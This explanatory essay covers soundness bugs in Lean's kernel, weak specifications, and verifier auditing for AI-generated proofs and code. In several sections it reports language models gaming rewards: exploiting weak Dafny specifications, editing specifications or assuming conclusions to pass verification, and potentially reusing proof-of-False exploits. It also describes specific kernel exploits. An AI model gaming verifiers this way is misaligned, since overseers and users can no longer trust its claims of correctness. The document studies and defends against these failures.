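Six days before the Collatz fix, the Lean team released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an exploit had to run inside the same process as the kernel, where a malicious program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Comparator runs the untrusted code in a sandbox and takes out only the finished proof. The Collatz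 exploit worked even against comparator, according to the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

*Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released in August, fixed several further soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

Lean can also accept a false proof without any fault in its kernel. Some proofs save time by running compiled code and trusting the result. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text-slicing function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty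 one, and Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and this list shows whether the proof relies on compiled code. EquiVM's proofs about Ethereum contracts carry this risk, while Blanc's avoid it.

### More kernels and a shared test suite

In October, Lean gained a command that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox, and a stricter mode that runs four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The language model Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept contradictory definitions if set theory is consistent.

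Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and on the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers while a program runs. Its developers therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same faults as Lean's, so a proof that passes both kernels is much better protected against them. This approach is partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's own consistency proof. But an error would now have to affect that proof in just the way needed to hide a flaw in con-leche.

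The Lean Kernel Arena runs dozens of checkers on a common set of tests, including 97 invalid proofs. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and only then by how few valid proofs they reject and how fast they run. The Collatz exploit is now one of the tests. An older official kernel accepts it, and the current one rejects it. A checker that rejects all 97 invalid proofs may still be unsound, but the tests should keep old mistakes from returning.

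### How rare errors add up

A checker's errors matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose a model makes a million proposals, of which 1 in 1,000 is right. The checker accepts all the right ones and, by mistake, 1 in 10,000 of the wrong ones. It then accepts 1,000 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. In general, if a fraction p of the proposals is right and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction e of the rest, then

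share of accepted answers that are wrong = e(1 − p) / (e(1 − p) + p).

| Proposals that are right | Right answers accepted, per million | Wrong answers accepted, per million | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The checker's error rate is the same in every row, but its acceptance is weaker evidence of a right answer on harder problems. On an impossible problem, every acceptance is a mistake. A model that makes 10,000 attempts to prove a false statement has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the checker is also incomplete and rejects half of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 9% to 17% in the second row.

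These figures assume that the checker errs at random, independently on each proposal. A real kernel is deterministic, so a proof that exploits one of its few bugs passes every time. Random proposals would almost never trigger the Collatz bug, so the error rate measured on them might be far below 1 in 10,000. But once a proposer has found a proof of False, it can reuse it to prove any statement, true or false, and the rate measured on random proposals no longer predicts its error rate. Spectre's attackers similarly chose which branches the processor would mispredict.

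A model can learn to exploit such holes during training even if nobody intends an attack. When a checker determines the reward in reinforcement learning, a correct proof and an exploit earn the same reward. Training may reinforce the exploit far more often, because one exploit may be accepted on every problem, while a correct proof solves only one. Suppose the model starts with the frequencies in the table's second row, and training raises right answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and accepted exploits from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10. Three quarters of the accepted answers are then wrong, even though the rise in the acceptance rate from about 0.1% to 40% looks like excellent progress.

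*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, who both expect models to cheat but disagree on whether people would notice. Max bets that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, gets attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found Lean's bugs because someone asked them to or while trying to earn reward.

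Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, thinks this is unlikely because exploits tend to be brittle. The malformed definition from the Collatz proof, for example, fails as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Comparator also exports the proof as inert data, so reviewers can examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code. He worries most about size, because an exploit is much harder to find in a hundred million lines than in a hundred. The Collatz proof supports his view so far, since Max concedes that anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat. But a proof about one function in a large program may not attract any reviewers, as a proof that claims to refute a famous conjecture does.

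### Full reward for the wrong program

If the specification is weak, a model can earn reward for wrong answers even when the checker works correctly. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source language models to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny program includes its specification, and a verifier uses a solver to check that the code meets it. Tan's training system put each model's answer into a complete program and based the reward on what the compiler and verifier reported.

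He used Group Relative Policy Optimization and variants of it. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same task, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the standard version, an answer with reward r gets the weight

(r − m) / s,

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Suppose one answer in eight passes, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The successful answer has a weight of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If the one success comes from a loophole, training strongly encourages the loophole and discourages seven attempts that may have been close to a real solution.

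The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then discovered that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. The verifier had worked correctly, because these programs did satisfy their specifications. For example, if the specification for a sorting task required only that the output be in order, and not that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

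Tan removed the tasks whose specifications were incomplete or open to exploitation. On the remaining tasks, he let the model see the verifier's messages and try again, and the share of programs verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The difference between 58.1% and 31.1% shows that a high score can be very misleading when nobody has examined the specifications, but it does not measure how much of the earlier reward came from loopholes, because both the tasks and the training had changed.

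### Auditing what the model submits

A model can also create its own loophole by editing the specification or by making the verifier assume what it should prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent this with an audit that overrides the verifier's result.

One of their examples is a function that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. Its specification has three parts:

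1. The position i is between 0 and the array's length.
2. If i is less than the length, the item at i is x.
3. No item before i is x.

If the model could delete the third part of the specification, it could write a function that always returns the array's length without checking any items. The first part would hold, and the second would not apply. Dafny would correctly verify this useless function against the weakened specification.

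The audit has two parts. A specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. A proof check looks for unchecked assumptions, new axioms, unproved lemmas and instructions to skip part of the program. Ma and colleagues set the scores so that cheating never pays:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
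| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

An incomplete proof earns credit for the proof obligations it meets, which are the separate facts that the verifier has to establish. Suppose a task has three obligations about the function's result and two about memory safety, and the program fails one of the first three. Results have a weight of 1 and safety 0.5, so the score is

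(1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78.

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones. For example, the loop invariant "true" would pass any verifier but wouldn't raise the score.

When the model only has to complete a proof, Ma and colleagues also test it on intermediate facts from a hidden reference proof. They insert these facts as assertions to be proved rather than as loop invariants, because the verifier could assume an invariant and leave the model less to prove.

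On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of generated programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a plain pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical training settings, the share reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real changes to Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

The proofs in the second benchmark, SWE-Proof, concern a separate model that captures the program's required behaviour, not the program itself. Despite a perfect verification score on the model, the agent did not solve every real issue. When it also had to change the real project, its changes passed the project's own withheld tests for 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6%.

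The audit also assumes that the original specification is correct. It would reject a program that deleted a requirement from a good sorting specification, but it would accept one that returns the empty list if that requirement had been missing from the start. Training needs both Tan's filtering and the audit by Ma and colleagues because they address different failures.

### Bugs beyond the proved code

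Even a good specification may cover only part of a program. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved its main functions correct. For example, they proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the program (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified.

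The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is an impressive result. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- **The archive reader.** This part of lean-zip reads a file's stated size from the archive and asks for that much memory without checking that the size is plausible. A tiny archive that claims to contain an enormous file makes the program crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part.
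- **Lean's runtime.** To reserve memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the array's size. If the size is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. The program can then write far past the end of that memory.

The first bug was outside the specification, and the second was in the trusted base. The second is more serious because it affected every Lean program that creates such arrays, verified or not. Neither bug contradicts the compression theorem, which describes what the functions compute if the runtime works as assumed. Gopinathan compares the result with an earlier study of CompCert, in which testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

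### True theorems with misleading statements

A theorem can also be true and fully proved but mean something other than what its readers think. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

His version relies on the fact that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Instead of requiring that two primes p and q add up to n, a statement might require that (p + q) − n = 0. This condition also holds when p + q is less than n, although it looks equivalent. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. Comparator ran six kernels on Karazoupis's proof, and all six correctly accepted it, because the statement as written is true. When he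 tested the first 999,998 even numbers from 6 upwards, 3 and 3 had the correct sum only for the number 6.

This matters for the large amount of mathematics AI now produces. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that such code is valuable evidence only after further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically for many of these papers.

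*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a related problem. A model that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper reports that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not follow the written proof. If the theorem's formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not confirm the written argument.

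### Which remedies help with what

One remedy for faulty kernels is to make them smaller. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems in the LCF tradition keep the kernel small by deriving complicated features from a few basic rules. Lean's history supports his argument. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about verifying a checker for Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel for speed, including the nested data types behind the Collatz bug, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs. Lean could keep the features by translating each complicated data type into simpler ones and checking the translation, which is translation validation applied to the proof assistant itself.

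Paulson is also sceptical of independent checkers. Writing in July, he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. The Collatz bug and the three that Selsam reported give a more mixed picture:

| Fault in the official checker | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| It skipped part of some data types (the Collatz bug) | An old version accepted the false proof because of a separate bug |
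| Its answer to a question could depend on which questions it had answered before | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
| It sometimes failed to reject an expression whose type it could not work out | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Not affected, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

A second checker therefore helps, but less than it would if its errors were fully independent of the first's. In the earlier calculation, a second checker with the same error rate and fully independent errors would cut the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong from 9% to about 0.001%. If it shared one in ten of the first checker's errors, the proportion would be about 1%. Shared errors are common when developers copy a design. The lean4lean checker also had the Collatz bug, because its handling of data types was ported from the official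 kernel. Training a proposer against both checkers would also push it toward proofs that pass both, including wrong ones like the Collatz proof.

Requiring several checkers to agree sacrifices some completeness, because one of them may reject a valid proof or fail to finish checking it. The extra checking takes a modest amount of time. For example, Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

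Adding more kernels cannot correct a wrong statement, as the Goldbach example shows. To guard against this error, someone other than the proposer has to set the specification before the proposer starts. Comparator supports this by comparing the finished proof with a trusted file that contains the intended statement, and Ma and colleagues' specification check does the same for programs. EquiVM's agents, however, drafted both the specifications and the proofs, so someone has to review those specifications independently.

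Tan's tasks also had fixed specifications, and the models still found the weak ones. A fixed specification therefore needs its own tests, which can be simple. A reviewer can check whether a useless program, such as one that always returns an empty list, would satisfy it. For a mathematical statement, the reviewer can try a few numbers. In the Goldbach example, it is enough to try 20 and notice that 3 + 3 is 6.
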